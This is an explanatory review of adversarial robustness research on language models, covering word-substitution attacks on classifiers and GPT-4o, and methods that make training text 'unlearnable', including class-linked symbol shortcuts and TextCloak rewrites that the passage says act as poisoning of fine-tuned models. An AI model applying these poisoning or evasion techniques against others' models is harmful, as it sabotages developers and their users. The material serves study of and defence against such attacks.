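In *Precision vs. Perturbation*, Mudryi and Ignatenko (2025) tested whether Ukrainian texts altered to fool small models also fool GPT-4o. They fine-tuned three BERT-style models on customer reviews rated one to five stars, news headlines on five topics, and Telegram posts, some of them manipulative.

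The first attack replaced one word per text. It tried every dictionary synonym of the common words in the text, inflected to fit the sentence, and kept the most damaging swap. This lowered accuracy by 2.7 to 12.6 points. The second attack, adapted from TextFooler, could replace several words and lowered accuracy by 10.6 to 40.3 points. The largest drop was on customer reviews, where one model went from 76.3% to 36.0% with about 113 queries per text. BERT-Attack lowered accuracy by 10.6 to 27.0 points.

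These losses were measured on the small classifiers. Mudryi and Ignatenko tested GPT-4o on altered texts that had fooled those classifiers, using a prompt with a few labelled examples. Each row of the table is based on 600 texts.

| Attack on the small classifiers | Texts | GPT-4o, originals | GPT-4o, altered | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Reviews | 44.0% | 29.0% | 15.0 |
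| TextFooler | Headlines | 61.8% | 61.0% | 0.8 |
| TextFooler | Telegram posts | 80.0% | 73.1% | 6.9 |
| BERT-Attack | Reviews | 28.8% | 21.0% | 7.8 |
| BERT-Attack | Headlines | 62.8% | 52.0% | 10.8 |
| BERT-Attack | Telegram posts | 72.0% | 64.2% | 7.8 |

The paper's abstract gives GPT-4o's losses as 6.9 to 15.0 points, which leaves out the headlines altered by TextFooler, where it lost almost nothing.

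The small classifiers got all of these texts right before the attack and none after it. GPT-4o lost at most 15 of its 44 points of accuracy, a net loss of about a third of the texts it had got right. Most of the damage therefore didn't transfer to GPT-4o, as with the IMDB reviews that Jin and colleagues altered to fool BERT.

GPT-4o may lose even less accuracy to swaps that preserve meaning, because Mudryi and Ignatenko judged only 38% to 51% of TextFooler's swaps acceptable in meaning and grammar. In one headline about Formula 1, TextFooler changed "teams" to "commands", because the Ukrainian word for "team" can also mean "command".

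GPT-4o's low accuracy on the original reviews has a separate cause. The difference between a four-star review and a five-star one is partly convention, which a fine-tuned model can learn from thousands of examples and a prompted model can't. Someone choosing between the two models would have to weigh GPT-4o's smaller losses under attack against its lower accuracy on the original reviews.

### Whether larger models lose less

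Yang and colleagues used the same attack on several sizes of each model, so their results are the clearest evidence on the effect of size. Larger T5 models were more robust on the topic tasks. The attack's success rate on AG News fell with each increase in size, from 58% for the smallest version (60 million weights) to 15% for the largest (11 billion). On DBpedia, it fell from 60% to 11%. The success rate against OPT on IMDB also fell steadily, from 23% to 15%.

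Other tasks don't follow this pattern. On SST-2, the attack success rate against T5 rose from 73% for the smallest version to 94% for the version with 770 million weights, then fell to 77% for the largest. Yang and colleagues suggest that a larger model's gradient may also help the attacker choose more damaging words. The two Llama models, with 7 and 13 billion weights, differed by less than one point on three tasks. On the other two they differed by three to four points, with the larger model's rate higher on one task and lower on the other.

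(Some of the figures for the largest T5 model contain errors. Its IMDB accuracy under attack is 31% in one table and 49% in another. The first figure belongs to a different model in the second table. On AG News, its listed accuracy under attack, 85%, doesn't match its success rate, which would imply 78%.)

Size makes no consistent difference to how vulnerable prompted models are. Zhang and colleagues tested a smaller and a larger version of Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 on four datasets, and attacks succeeded more often against the larger version in six of the twelve comparisons. Sharma and colleagues found no general relation between size and attack success rate, even though larger Llama models were more accurate on the original questions. In *Breaking the Reviewer*, all five attacks raised the scores GPT-4o gave the ICLR papers by more than those GPT-4o-mini gave.

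The results may be mixed partly because a larger model gets more of the difficult texts right. Some of these answers are correct by only a small margin, so an attack can easily reverse them. Accuracy under attack can then improve with model size while the attack's success rate stays the same or rises.

### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

A fair comparison would require running the same attack on one model twice, once with only a prompt and once after fine-tuning, but none of these studies does that. Mudryi and Ignatenko's comparison is biased against the fine-tuned models because the attacker searched for texts that fooled those models, not for texts that fooled GPT-4o.

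The closest comparison is between two ways of fine-tuning OPT on IMDB. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned one version to complete a prompt with "positive" or "negative", and the other with a classification head, an extra layer that outputs one score per class. For the smallest model, the attack succeeded on 23% of reviews with the prompt and 32% with the head. For the next size up, the rates were 19% and 27%. For models with 1.3 billion weights or more, the rates differed by at most 1.5 points.

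Even the gap for small models may reflect how the attack works more than how robust the models are. The attack searches for the nearest point at which the answer changes, and Yang and colleagues think that point is easier to find when the model has an output head with only two outputs than when the head covers a whole vocabulary.

Yang and colleagues also tested instruction tuning, which trains a model on many tasks phrased as instructions. They compared T5 with Flan-T5, a version of T5 tuned on more than a thousand such tasks. On IMDB, Flan-T5 was easier to attack at four of the five sizes. At 3 billion weights, for instance, the attack success rate was 75% for Flan-T5 and 64% for T5. They suspect that the instruction data included tasks similar to IMDB, which might have made the influential words easier to find, but they didn't test this.

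The method of fine-tuning made almost no difference. Yang and colleagues tested three models with and without LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Each model's two success rates differed by at most half a point. Storing the weights with fewer bits, which saves memory, had no consistent effect either.

### Fine-tuning on clean data from a related task

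Developers with little data for a task often fine-tune a model on a larger related dataset first. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (Turbal, Mazur et al., 2025) tests whether this extra stage makes models easier to attack. It uses three datasets, labelled for hate speech, political bias and gender bias. The direct method fine-tunes a model on 600 texts from the target dataset. The two-stage method fine-tunes it on 12,000 texts from one of the other datasets, then on a small set from the target. All the training texts are unaltered.

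Turbal and colleagues attacked the resulting models with TextFooler and A2T. A2T ranks words by gradient and, like TextFooler, takes substitutes from counter-fitted vectors. The table gives the A2T results for one order, hate speech followed by gender bias. Each cell compares the direct method with the two-stage method. RoBERTa is a version of BERT with more pretraining, and Phi-2 and Gemma are text generators with 2 to 3 billion weights.

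| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under A2T |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 76.3% → 78.5% | 63.8% → 60.0% |
| GPT-2-medium | 74.3% → 80.7% | 56.3% → 58.8% |
| GPT-2-large | 78.0% → 80.8% | 58.2% → 54.2% |
| GPT-2-xl (LoRA) | 82.8% → 83.8% | 58.5% → 56.0% |
| BERT | 76.8% → 79.2% | 57.3% → 51.2% |
| BERT-large | 74.3% → 80.5% | 49.3% → 58.3% |
| RoBERTa | 80.7% → 79.8% | 60.7% → 52.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 80.7% → 84.0% | 59.0% → 64.3% |
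| Phi-2 (LoRA) | 80.3% → 84.0% | 56.3% → 60.3% |
| Gemma 2B (LoRA) | 78.8% → 80.8% | 50.3% → 48.5% |

For BERT and four other models, the extra stage raised clean accuracy and lowered accuracy under attack. RoBERTa did worse on both measures. The remaining four did better on both, including BERT-large, which gained nine points under attack. Each test set has 1,000 texts, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance.

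Results for the other dataset orders are similarly mixed. Across ten models, six orders and two attacks, the attack success rate rose in 88 of 120 comparisons. The extra stage raised clean accuracy in 34 of the 60 combinations of model and order. Testing those 34 under both attacks gives 68 comparisons, and accuracy under attack fell in 47 of them. A developer who checks only clean accuracy would therefore often miss a loss of robustness, though the loss doesn't always occur.

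Fine-tuning sometimes lowers clean accuracy and raises accuracy under attack instead. When Phi-2 was trained on hate speech before political bias, its clean accuracy fell from 74.5% to 70.8%, while its accuracy under TextFooler rose from 18.5% to 28.3%.

Turbal and colleagues conclude that the extra stage harms larger models less. The attack success rate rose in every comparison for RoBERTa but in two thirds of them for RoBERTa-large. It rose in 92% of comparisons for BERT and 75% for BERT-large. The evidence for still larger models is harder to interpret because the researchers fine-tuned those with LoRA, so both size and training method changed. The rate rose in 75% of comparisons for GPT-2-xl and 50% for the smaller GPT-2-large.

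The paper suggests several possible causes, including forgetting and reliance on superficial clues from the first dataset, but doesn't test them separately. The amount of data is another possible factor, since the two-stage models were trained on about 20 times as many labelled texts. A comparison with models trained on 12,000 extra texts from the target dataset would show whether the change of task matters.

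Turbal and colleagues also trained BERT on all three datasets in turn and then retested it on the first, hate speech. Its clean accuracy had fallen from 78.1% to 69.9%, but its accuracy under A2T had barely changed, from 54.3% to 55.0%. The attack success rate therefore fell from 31% to 22%, although the model had not become better at resisting the attack. It now misclassified more of the original texts, probably including many that the attack would have turned into errors anyway.

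## What a model learns when it is trained on perturbed text

What a model learns from a perturbed text depends on the text's label and on whether the edit raised or lowered the model's loss. Let $J(x, y)$ be a model's loss on text $x$ with label $y$, and let $x'$ be the edited text.

| Training text | What the edit does | Label it carries |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial text with its true label | Raises $J(x', y)$ | The original label $y$ |
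| Relabelled text | Lowers $J(x', t)$ for some other class $t$ | The other class $t$ |
| Unlearnable text | Lowers $J(x', y)$ | The original label $y$ |

All three can look like an ordinary text with one odd word. In an earlier example, a classifier rated "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive but "Spotless performance by the actor" as negative. Training on the "spotless" version labeled as positive corrects that mistake, while training on it labeled as negative seems to teach the mistake. Making the review unlearnable would require a word that makes "positive" even easier to predict, so that the rest of the sentence has almost no effect on training.

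### Adversarial text with its true label

An attack finds wordings that a model gets wrong, which makes them useful training material if the labels are right. Suppose that a two-class model gives the correct class a probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, where $z$ is its score for that class. The loss is $J = -\log p$, and its derivative is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z} = -(1 - p)$$

Training therefore changes the model very little on a text it already classifies correctly with high confidence. In an example from Morris and colleagues, BERT rated a film review as positive with 99.5% confidence, and TextFooler's version of it as negative with 54.8% confidence. The factor $1 - p$ is 0.005 for the original and 0.548 for the altered version, so training on the altered version pushes the score about 110 times as hard.

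Training pushes the model toward a label just as strongly when the label is wrong. An edit can make the original label wrong by changing the meaning enough to change the correct answer. In another review, TextFooler changed "beautifully articulated portrayals that are subtle" to "terribly jointed portrayals that are inconspicuous". A model trained on the new version with the old label learns to treat "terribly" as a sign of praise.

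What a model learns about rare words is especially easy to distort, and many of TextFooler's substitutes are rare. Suppose "pompous" occurs in six training reviews, all negative. Adding six altered reviews, all labelled positive, in which "pompous" has replaced "powerful" would make the word look neutral. If the substitute is a real synonym, the same number of examples can fill a gap in what the model knows.

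### Adding TextFooler and TFAdjusted examples to the training data

Morris and colleagues tested whether stricter limits on changes in meaning produce better training data. They attacked all 9,595 training sentences in MR, the film-review dataset. TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples, and TFAdjusted, their stricter version, produced 825. They added each set of examples, with the original labels, to a separate copy of the training data. They then fine-tuned BERT on each combined set for ten epochs, repeating this with five random seeds.

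Neither set had a strong effect on clean accuracy. TextFooler's examples lowered it, while TFAdjusted's raised it slightly. Morris and colleagues plot these results without giving exact figures.

The direction of the effect fits the idea that changes of meaning act as wrong labels, and its small size isn't surprising. The label judgements that Jin and colleagues and Dyrmishi and colleagues collected suggest that 4% to 8% of TextFooler's examples have wrong labels. That would be roughly 300 to 590 of the 7,382 texts, or 2% to 3.5% of the enlarged training set.

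But the two sets also differ in size. TextFooler's examples made up 43% of the enlarged training data and TFAdjusted's only 8%, so the difference in accuracy could come from the number of examples, their quality or both. Adding 825 randomly chosen TextFooler examples would have distinguished between the two explanations.

The experiment also keeps every original sentence in the training data. It therefore measures whether adding perturbed text helps or harms a model that can learn the task from clean text, and gives little evidence about what a model could learn from perturbed text alone.

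### Training on altered text alone

If altered text replaces the originals, the model has to learn the task from the new wording, which may be a poor guide to ordinary text even if people understand it. *Chain Association-based Attacking and Shielding Natural Language Processing Systems* (Huang and Chen, 2024) attacks Chinese classifiers with chains of associations. One chain replaces the Chinese word for "naive" with Chinese characters that sound like the English word but literally mean "take clothes". A reader can work out the intended word from the context. A model trained on this text with the correct label might learn what the disguised word means, but that won't help it with ordinary texts that contain the usual word.

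Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TextCloak*, trained models on altered text with none of the original wording. They wanted to stop developers from fine-tuning language models on other people's text without permission, but some of their comparisons also show the effect of ordinary changes. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, on about 1,100 to 1,200 questions per dataset. They altered only the questions, leaving the correct answers and any multiple-choice options unchanged, and tested the models on unaltered questions.

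| Training questions | School science (ARC-Challenge) | Mathematics (MATH) | Medicine (MedQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no fine-tuning) | 78.7% | 20.7% | 63.6% |
| Original wording | 91.9% | 38.5% | 67.3% |
| Five random word fragments at the start | 91.3% | 38.1% | 63.9% |
| Five random word fragments at the end | 91.2% | 36.6% | 62.8% |
| Paraphrase by an untrained rewriter | 81.8% | 36.3% | 64.7% |
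| Rewrite that loses most of the meaning | 89.6% | 37.6% | 63.6% |

The random fragments and the paraphrases change the form of the questions, while the rewrites in the last row change their content (their average similarity to the originals was only 0.12). Yet on mathematics, training on these rewrites gave almost the same accuracy as training on the real problems.

The mathematics training data contained problems and final answers but no worked solutions. A model can't learn much mathematics from a correct answer attached to the wrong problem, so most of the rise from 20.7% probably came from something else, such as learning to give the answer in the expected form. Large language models know a great deal about these tasks before fine-tuning, so their test scores are a poor measure of what they learned from the training questions.

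Fine-tuning BERT on perturbed reviews alone, then testing it on ordinary reviews, would show more clearly how much of the training signal survives perturbation. BERT's new classification layer starts with random weights, so it has to learn from the labelled examples which output means "positive".

### Relabelled images that still teach the task

An image classifier can learn to recognise ordinary pictures from a training set in which nearly every label looks wrong. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, began with a normally trained classifier. For each training picture $x$, they chose a target class $t$ and made a tiny change that led the classifier to output $t$:

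$$x_{adv} = \arg\min_{\|x' - x\| \leq \epsilon} J(x', t)$$

Researchers gave each altered picture a new label, $t$, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labeled "cat". They then trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on ordinary pictures with their correct labels.

One version of the experiment assigned target classes at random, and the other used a fixed rule, such as relabelling every dog as a cat. The datasets were CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small pictures, and a restricted version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

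| Training data | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, target class set by a rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The new classifier must therefore have learned something from the tiny changes that also helps with ordinary pictures.

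Ilyas and colleagues explain this with the idea of predictive but fragile features. For a task with two labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, they call a feature $f$ useful if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] \geq \rho > 0$$

The feature is robust if it still agrees with the label after an attacker has made the most damaging permitted change $\delta$ to each picture:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta} \, y \cdot f(x + \delta)\right] \geq \gamma > 0$$

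For example, suppose a feature is always $+1$ or $-1$ and matches the label in 90% of pictures. Its average agreement with the label is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, so it is useful. If an attacker can flip its sign in any picture with an invisible change, its worst-case agreement is $-1$. Ordinary training rewards the model for using this feature because it lowers the loss as much as an equally predictive feature that people can see.

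On this account, the tiny changes add fragile features of the target class, so an altered picture of a dog labeled "cat" contains patterns, invisible to people, that also occur in ordinary pictures of cats.

The altered pictures might also contain faint visible signs of the target class. Ilyas and colleagues mention a follow-up by Gabriel Goh, which found that such signs could account for a small part of the accuracy with random targets. These signs can't explain the result with the fixed rule, because there the visible features are consistently paired with the wrong class, and a model that used them would do worse on ordinary pictures.

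The finding doesn't apply to every adversarial example. Preetum Nakkiran created adversarial pictures that fooled the original classifier but not other models, and a new classifier couldn't learn the task from them. Ilyas and colleagues report that, of five network designs, those that learned most from the relabelled pictures were also the most easily fooled by adversarial pictures made for the original network. Both results suggest that a model can learn the task from adversarial examples only if they use features that different models share.

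### Whether relabelled text would do the same

It isn't clear whether anyone has repeated the relabelling experiment with text. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) do use the idea of fragile features with BERT, but to design a defence. They add a layer that compresses BERT's output before it reaches the classifier. Training penalises this layer for passing on information about the text, so the layer should keep mainly what the task needs.

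The compression made the classifier harder to attack and barely reduced its clean accuracy, which fell from 94.5% to 94.2% on AG News and stayed at 91.5% on IMDB. If the layer did remove fragile features, the model evidently did not need them. They might still have been predictive, because other features could carry the same information. Training a model on the fragile features alone, as Ilyas and colleagues did with images, would show whether they were.

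Zhang and colleagues also measured how much each word contributed to the correct prediction. On sentences altered by TextFooler, words that matched the sentence's sentiment contributed more with the compression layer than without it. This is weak evidence that the layer selects robust features, because, as they acknowledge, the measure tends to rise whenever the model becomes more accurate.

Hauser and colleagues report that TextFooler's substitutes are associated with the wrong class more often than the words they replace. This gives some idea of what a text version would show. Suppose an attacker alters World news items until a model classifies them as Sports, then labels them "Sports". Some of the inserted words would also be more common in real sports news, so a new model could learn something useful from them.

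The gain would probably be small. The inserted words are rare, so few ordinary test texts would contain them. The IMDB reviews that Jin and colleagues altered seldom fooled other networks, so those reviews probably contain few features that different models share. The altered entailment examples fooled other networks more often, but where an edit had changed the correct answer, relabelling would only correct the label.

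Such an experiment would therefore need a check that the altered texts still belong to their original class. Otherwise, a good result could come from ordinary texts with correct labels.

### Edits that lower the training loss

Text can also become less useful for training because it is too easy to classify. Li, Liu and Gao (2023), in *Make Text Unlearnable*, wanted to let people publish text without helping companies train models on it. They adapted a method designed for images, which solves two minimisation problems at once:

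$$\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{\eta_i} J\big(f_\theta(x_i \circ \eta_i), y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i \circ \eta_i$ is the $i$-th text after an edit $\eta_i$, which replaces one word. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss. The inner minimisation chooses the edit that reduces the loss further. Adversarial training instead maximises the loss over edits to find the most damaging one.

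To find the edit, Li and colleagues use the same gradient score that attackers use for word substitution, but choose the substitute $s$ with the lowest score instead of the highest. The original word's vector, $e(w)$, is the same for every candidate at that position, so they can leave it out and minimise $e(s) \cdot \nabla_{e(w)} J$. In the earlier invented example, an attacker would choose the substitute that scored 0.7, while someone making unlearnable text would choose the one that scored $-0.35$.

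The score usually gives the correct direction of the change in loss but can greatly underestimate its size. With an untrained LSTM, one swap lowered the loss from 0.6931 to 0.6833, a drop of about 0.01, while the estimated drop was 0.0004. The starting loss equals $\ln 2$, the loss of a model that gives both classes the same probability.

### How label-linked words become shortcuts

Li and colleagues trained small LSTMs on SST-2 (film-review sentences) and AG News, choosing new edits every 30 training steps. The first set of edits, chosen before the models had learned anything, spoiled the training data more than the final set did.

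A simplified classifier shows why. Suppose that it averages the vectors of the $T$ words in a text and takes the dot product with a weight vector $v$ to get a score for "positive". If $p$ is the probability it gives to "positive", the gradient for each word's vector is

$$\nabla_{e(w)} J = \begin{cases} -(1-p)\,v/T & \text{for a positive text} \\ \;\;\;p\,v/T & \text{for a negative text} \end{cases}$$

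The best substitute is the word with the largest value of $e(s) \cdot v$ for every positive text and the word with the smallest value for every negative text. Without further constraints, the search would therefore insert one word into all the positive texts and another into all the negative ones.

The edits to real text came close to this. In the first set, the classes shared no substitute words. On AG News, in each class, five words made up 91% to 100% of the substitutions. On SST-2, where a similarity rule limited the choice of substitutes, the top five made up 60% in negative reviews and 87% in positive ones. In later sets, made with a partly trained network, the classes overlapped more.

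An inserted word that appears in only one class gives the model a shortcut. Once the model has learned this shortcut, $p$ is close to 1, so the factor $1 - p$ is close to zero and the rest of the text has almost no further effect on the weights. Ordinary test texts don't contain the inserted word, so the model has to classify them using what it learned before then. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on SST-2 with artificial shortcuts like this, its gradients had almost vanished after about 250 steps.

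The artificial shortcuts were much simpler than the original search. Li and colleagues inserted one symbol into every positive review and another into every negative one, and the position made no difference. Ending positive reviews with "!" and negative ones with "@" also worked. For questions about a passage, they put a symbol next to the answer, because the search had placed nearly all its edits there. These symbols also disrupted training for BERT and RoBERTa, although the patterns had been found using much smaller networks.

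Perturbing the training text can even prevent a model from learning to recognize one particular class. Li and colleagues inserted the letter "a" into the World items in AG News and left the other three classes unchanged. On unmodified test items, BERT fine-tuned on this data correctly classified 93% of those in the other classes but only 1.5% of those in World. It had apparently learned that an item without the extra letter isn't World news.

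### How much meaning the edits keep

Adding symbols leaves a text's wording intact, but substituting words often changes its meaning. On SST-2, Li and colleagues required a word similarity of at least 0.5, the same loose threshold that let TextFooler use poor synonyms. In one review, "humor and lightness" became "humor and commander-in-chief". Li and colleagues applied no similarity rule to AG News or to passages with questions, because it made the search too slow. They argue that one substitution is unlikely to change the meaning of a longer text, but it can easily change a fact reported in a news item.

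Raising the similarity threshold weakens the method. At a threshold of 0.5, the search replaced "charming" with "award-winning", and at 0.9 it chose "lovely". Li and colleagues report that the edits at 0.9 did little to prevent learning. A model has more difficulty using a wider range of close synonyms as a shortcut, because no single word appears in most texts of a class.

### Unlearnable text for large language models

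Label-linked words work less well for tasks without fixed classes. When Zhao and colleagues applied Li and colleagues' word-substitution method to questions for Qwen3-8B, average test accuracy fell by only 1.9 points. Adding five random word fragments to the end of each question lowered it by 2.7 points.

Their own system, TextCloak, looks for rewrites that make a model do worse on new questions, even if they don't make the training questions easier. A language model rewrites a small batch of questions in four different ways. For each version, Zhao and colleagues fine-tune a copy of Qwen3-8B for one step and measure its loss on a few clean questions, $L_{val}$. The rewriter then receives a reward of

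$$r = L_{val} + \min(0, S_{sem} - 0.9) + \min(0, S_{nat} - 0.9)$$

$S_{sem}$ is the cosine similarity between the old and new texts. $S_{nat}$ falls below 1 if the new text is less predictable to GPT-2 than the old one. Reinforcement learning makes the rewriter more likely to produce versions that scored above the average of the four.

The two limits of 0.9 are penalties, so a rewrite can break them and still earn a high reward. A rewrite with a similarity of 0.85 loses only 0.05. The similarity score also compares each question together with its answer, which raises the score because the answer doesn't change.

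The table gives Qwen3-8B's results on unaltered test questions. MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, RACE tests reading comprehension, and HumanEval tests programming.

| Test set | No fine-tuning | Trained on clean text | Trained on text altered by Li and colleagues' method | Trained on TextCloak's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 78.7% | 91.9% | 91.4% | 37.7% |
| MATH | 20.7% | 38.5% | 38.3% | 34.5% |
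| MMLU-Pro | 36.3% | 49.1% | 47.4% | 39.9% |
| RACE | 76.6% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 83.8% |
| HumanEval | 74.0% | 80.2% | 77.1% | 72.9% |
| MedQA | 63.6% | 67.3% | 63.4% | 41.2% |
| Average | 58.3% | 69.4% | 67.5% | 51.7% |

The average loss of 17.7 points compared with clean training comes mostly from ARC-Challenge and MedQA, where training on TextCloak's text left the model much worse than it was before training. The same text still gave 78% of the improvement that clean text gave on MATH, and 57% on RACE. "Unlearnable" is therefore too strong a word for the effect on MATH and RACE, and too weak for the damage on ARC-Challenge and MedQA. The HumanEval result means little because the test had only 32 problems.

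Human raters and three language models judged 20 examples from each dataset on a three-point scale. TextCloak's questions scored 2.91 for usefulness to a person trying to answer them, compared with 2.99 for the originals and 1.65 for Li and colleagues' method. The raters judged usability, which is a weaker requirement than having the same meaning as the original.

In one mathematics problem, TextCloak inserted the words "After locating the other endpoint". The new version had a similarity score of 0.988 and the same answer, but it reveals a step of the solution. A model trained on such problems might learn to depend on hints that the test problems don't contain.

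### What causes the damage

The reward for harming the model explains only part of TextCloak's effect. Zhao and colleagues trained another rewriter without that reward, using only the rewards for similarity and naturalness. Training on its questions still lowered MedQA accuracy from 67.3% to 47.0%, more than three quarters of the full system's effect. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy fell to 74.4%, compared with 42.7% for the full system in the same set of runs.

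The reverse test kept the reward for harm but removed the limits on similarity and naturalness. The rewriter then produced the largely meaningless questions described earlier, which did little damage. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the two limits keep the rewriter from exploiting flaws in its reward.

Another possible explanation is that the rewriter leaks answers into the questions. It is given each answer along with the question, and the similarity score includes the answer, so hints about the answer don't necessarily lower the score. Such hints would create a shortcut without any class labels. Counting how often the rewritten questions reveal the answer would test this.

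The scoring may also exaggerate the losses. Before fine-tuning, two other capable models, GPT-OSS-20B and Phi-4, scored 21.6% and 18.6% on ARC-Challenge, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. They probably gave many answers in a form that the scoring didn't recognise. Adding five random fragments to the end of each training question lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 55.6% to 12.3%, a larger drop than TextCloak caused. Some of TextCloak's damage could therefore come from changing the form of the model's answers.

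### Countermeasures and the effect of dose

Simple marks are easy to remove once someone notices them. A developer who sees that every positive review ends with "!" can delete the final punctuation before training. Li and colleagues think most methods for removing bias from training data would miss such marks, because the developer has to specify the bias in advance.

TextCloak's edits vary more, so they are harder to remove. Zhao and colleagues tried lowercasing the text, removing punctuation and extra spaces, paraphrasing the questions, and adversarial training. Adversarial training recovered the most accuracy and removing punctuation the least, but they report that the protection remained effective against all of these methods.

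Mixing in clean text is another countermeasure, but its effect differs greatly between the two methods. Li and colleagues trained BERT on a small clean part of SST-2 and then added the rest of the data, either unaltered or marked with symbols.

| Share of the data added | Change in accuracy, unaltered text | Change in accuracy, marked text |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | +6 points | +1 point |
| 90% | +4 points | +1 point |
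| 80% | +2 points | 0 points |

BERT learned very little from the marked reviews, but they didn't undo what it had learned from the clean ones. Even with 95% of the reviews marked, accuracy was only five points below that of a model trained entirely on clean text. The effect was worse for questions about a passage. When 80% of the training data was marked, adding the marked portion lowered the score by 9 points, while adding the same data without marks raised it by 12.

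TextCloak lowers accuracy much more, even with only a small share of the training data rewritten. Zhao and colleagues replaced 20% of 1,000 training questions with rewritten ones, and accuracy fell from 91.7% to 49.2% on ARC-Challenge and from 63.9% to 31.3% on MedQA. When the unchanged 80% came from a similar dataset instead, accuracy was almost the same on MedQA and lower, at 40.8%, on ARC-Challenge.

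After fine-tuning on the 200 rewritten questions and 800 clean ones, the model did far worse than it had before any fine-tuning. If the rewritten questions had merely taught it nothing, the clean ones should still have helped. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes unlearnable data from data poisoning mainly by its purpose, which is to protect the data rather than to sabotage a model. Judged by its effect in this test, TextCloak is a form of poisoning, and it would harm a developer who had accidentally collected only a few protected texts.

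## How far a little fine-tuning restores accuracy on a known perturbation

A few hundred perturbed examples with correct labels can undo most of the harm from some perturbations and almost none of the harm from others. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, use this difference to find out why a model fails. They give a trained model a small dose of the texts that mislead it, as a vaccine does with a pathogen, and check how well it adapts. (The similarly named method in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) is unrelated and aims to suppress unwanted traits in language models.)

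### The procedure and its three outcomes

The experiment uses a model trained on an ordinary dataset and a second dataset of perturbed examples, split into a small training set and a test set. Liu and colleagues first measure the gap between the model's accuracy on the original test set and its accuracy on the perturbed one. They then continue training the model on up to 1,000 perturbed examples, stop once accuracy on held-out original data has not improved for five epochs, and measure accuracy on both test sets again.

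If fine-tuning closes the gap without lowering original accuracy, the original training data probably lacked variety, since a few examples were enough. If neither accuracy changes, Liu and colleagues conclude that the model itself has a weakness. If original accuracy falls, the two datasets conflict, whether or not accuracy on the perturbed texts has improved. For instance, they may have different proportions of each label, or one may contain a pattern that predicts the label only in that dataset.

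Let $O$ be the accuracy on original texts before the extra fine-tuning, and let $C$ and $C'$ be the accuracy on perturbed texts before and after it. The share of the gap recovered is

$$R = \frac{C' - C}{O - C}$$

The share of the accuracy gap that fine-tuning recovers means little without the change in accuracy on the original texts. Suppose a model scores 80% on original texts and 50% on perturbed ones. If fine-tuning raises the second figure to 77%, the model has recovered $27/30$, or 90%, of the gap. If it instead scores 70% on both sets after fine-tuning, the two accuracies are equal, but the model has recovered only $20/30$, or 67%, of the gap. The rest closed because the model got worse on the original texts.

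### Results on six test sets

Five of the six datasets that Liu and colleagues used concern entailment. They come from a suite of "stress tests" that Naik and colleagues built in 2018, mostly by editing MultiNLI. The sixth, Adversarial SQuAD, adds a distracting sentence to each reading-comprehension passage. All the models they tested predate BERT.

| Test set | What differs from the original | Meaning preserved? | Result of fine-tuning |
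|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | Yes | Gap almost closes, original accuracy holds |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | Yes | Gap almost closes, original accuracy holds |
| Spelling errors | Misspelled words, such as "ordets" | Yes, if the reader can recover the word | Little change on either set |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the premise | Yes | Little change on either set |
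| Numerical reasoning | New sentence pairs about quantities | No, these aren't rewordings | Gap closes, original accuracy falls |
| Adversarial SQuAD | A distracting sentence at the end of the passage | No, but the correct answer stays the same | Gap partly closes, original accuracy falls |

The entailment model ESIM closed over 90% of the performance gap on the word-overlap and negation sets after fine-tuning on 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the size of its original training set. Fine-tuning on 400 Adversarial SQuAD examples closed about 60% of the gap for the reading-comprehension model BiDAF, but its performance on the original questions fell by 7%.

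The spelling result is weaker evidence of a flaw in the model than Liu and colleagues suggest. A tautology adds the same few words every time, but misspellings take many forms, so 1,000 examples may be too few to learn from. Liu and colleagues did test one other explanation, that a model which reads whole words can't recognise misspelled ones, but a version of ESIM that also read individual characters recovered no better. On the length-mismatch set, ESIM's gap was only 2.5 points before fine-tuning, so there was little to recover.

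The figures for perturbed texts are also somewhat inflated, because Liu and colleagues tried several learning rates for each number of examples and reported the best result on the perturbed set. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights.

### Recovery by learning the pattern

A model can close the gap without learning the skill that a test set is supposed to measure. ESIM closed the entire gap on numerical reasoning after 100 examples, which is hardly enough to learn arithmetic from. Liu and colleagues found that three rules classify 82% of that set correctly:

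1. If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction".
2. If the hypothesis contains either phrase, answer "neutral".
3. If only the premise contains either phrase, answer "entailment".

The second rule alone covers 2,664 of the 7,596 examples and is right for 95% of them. A model that learns it will make mistakes on ordinary sentence pairs, where "more than" doesn't imply a neutral label, which would explain why original accuracy fell.

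Skewed labels can produce the same result. Another stress test replaces words with their antonyms, and every example in it is labeled "contradiction". A model could score 100% on it by always giving that answer, but would then get only about a third of a balanced three-class test right. Liu and colleagues left this set out of their main analysis because the method isn't very informative about a model when nearly all the labels are the same.

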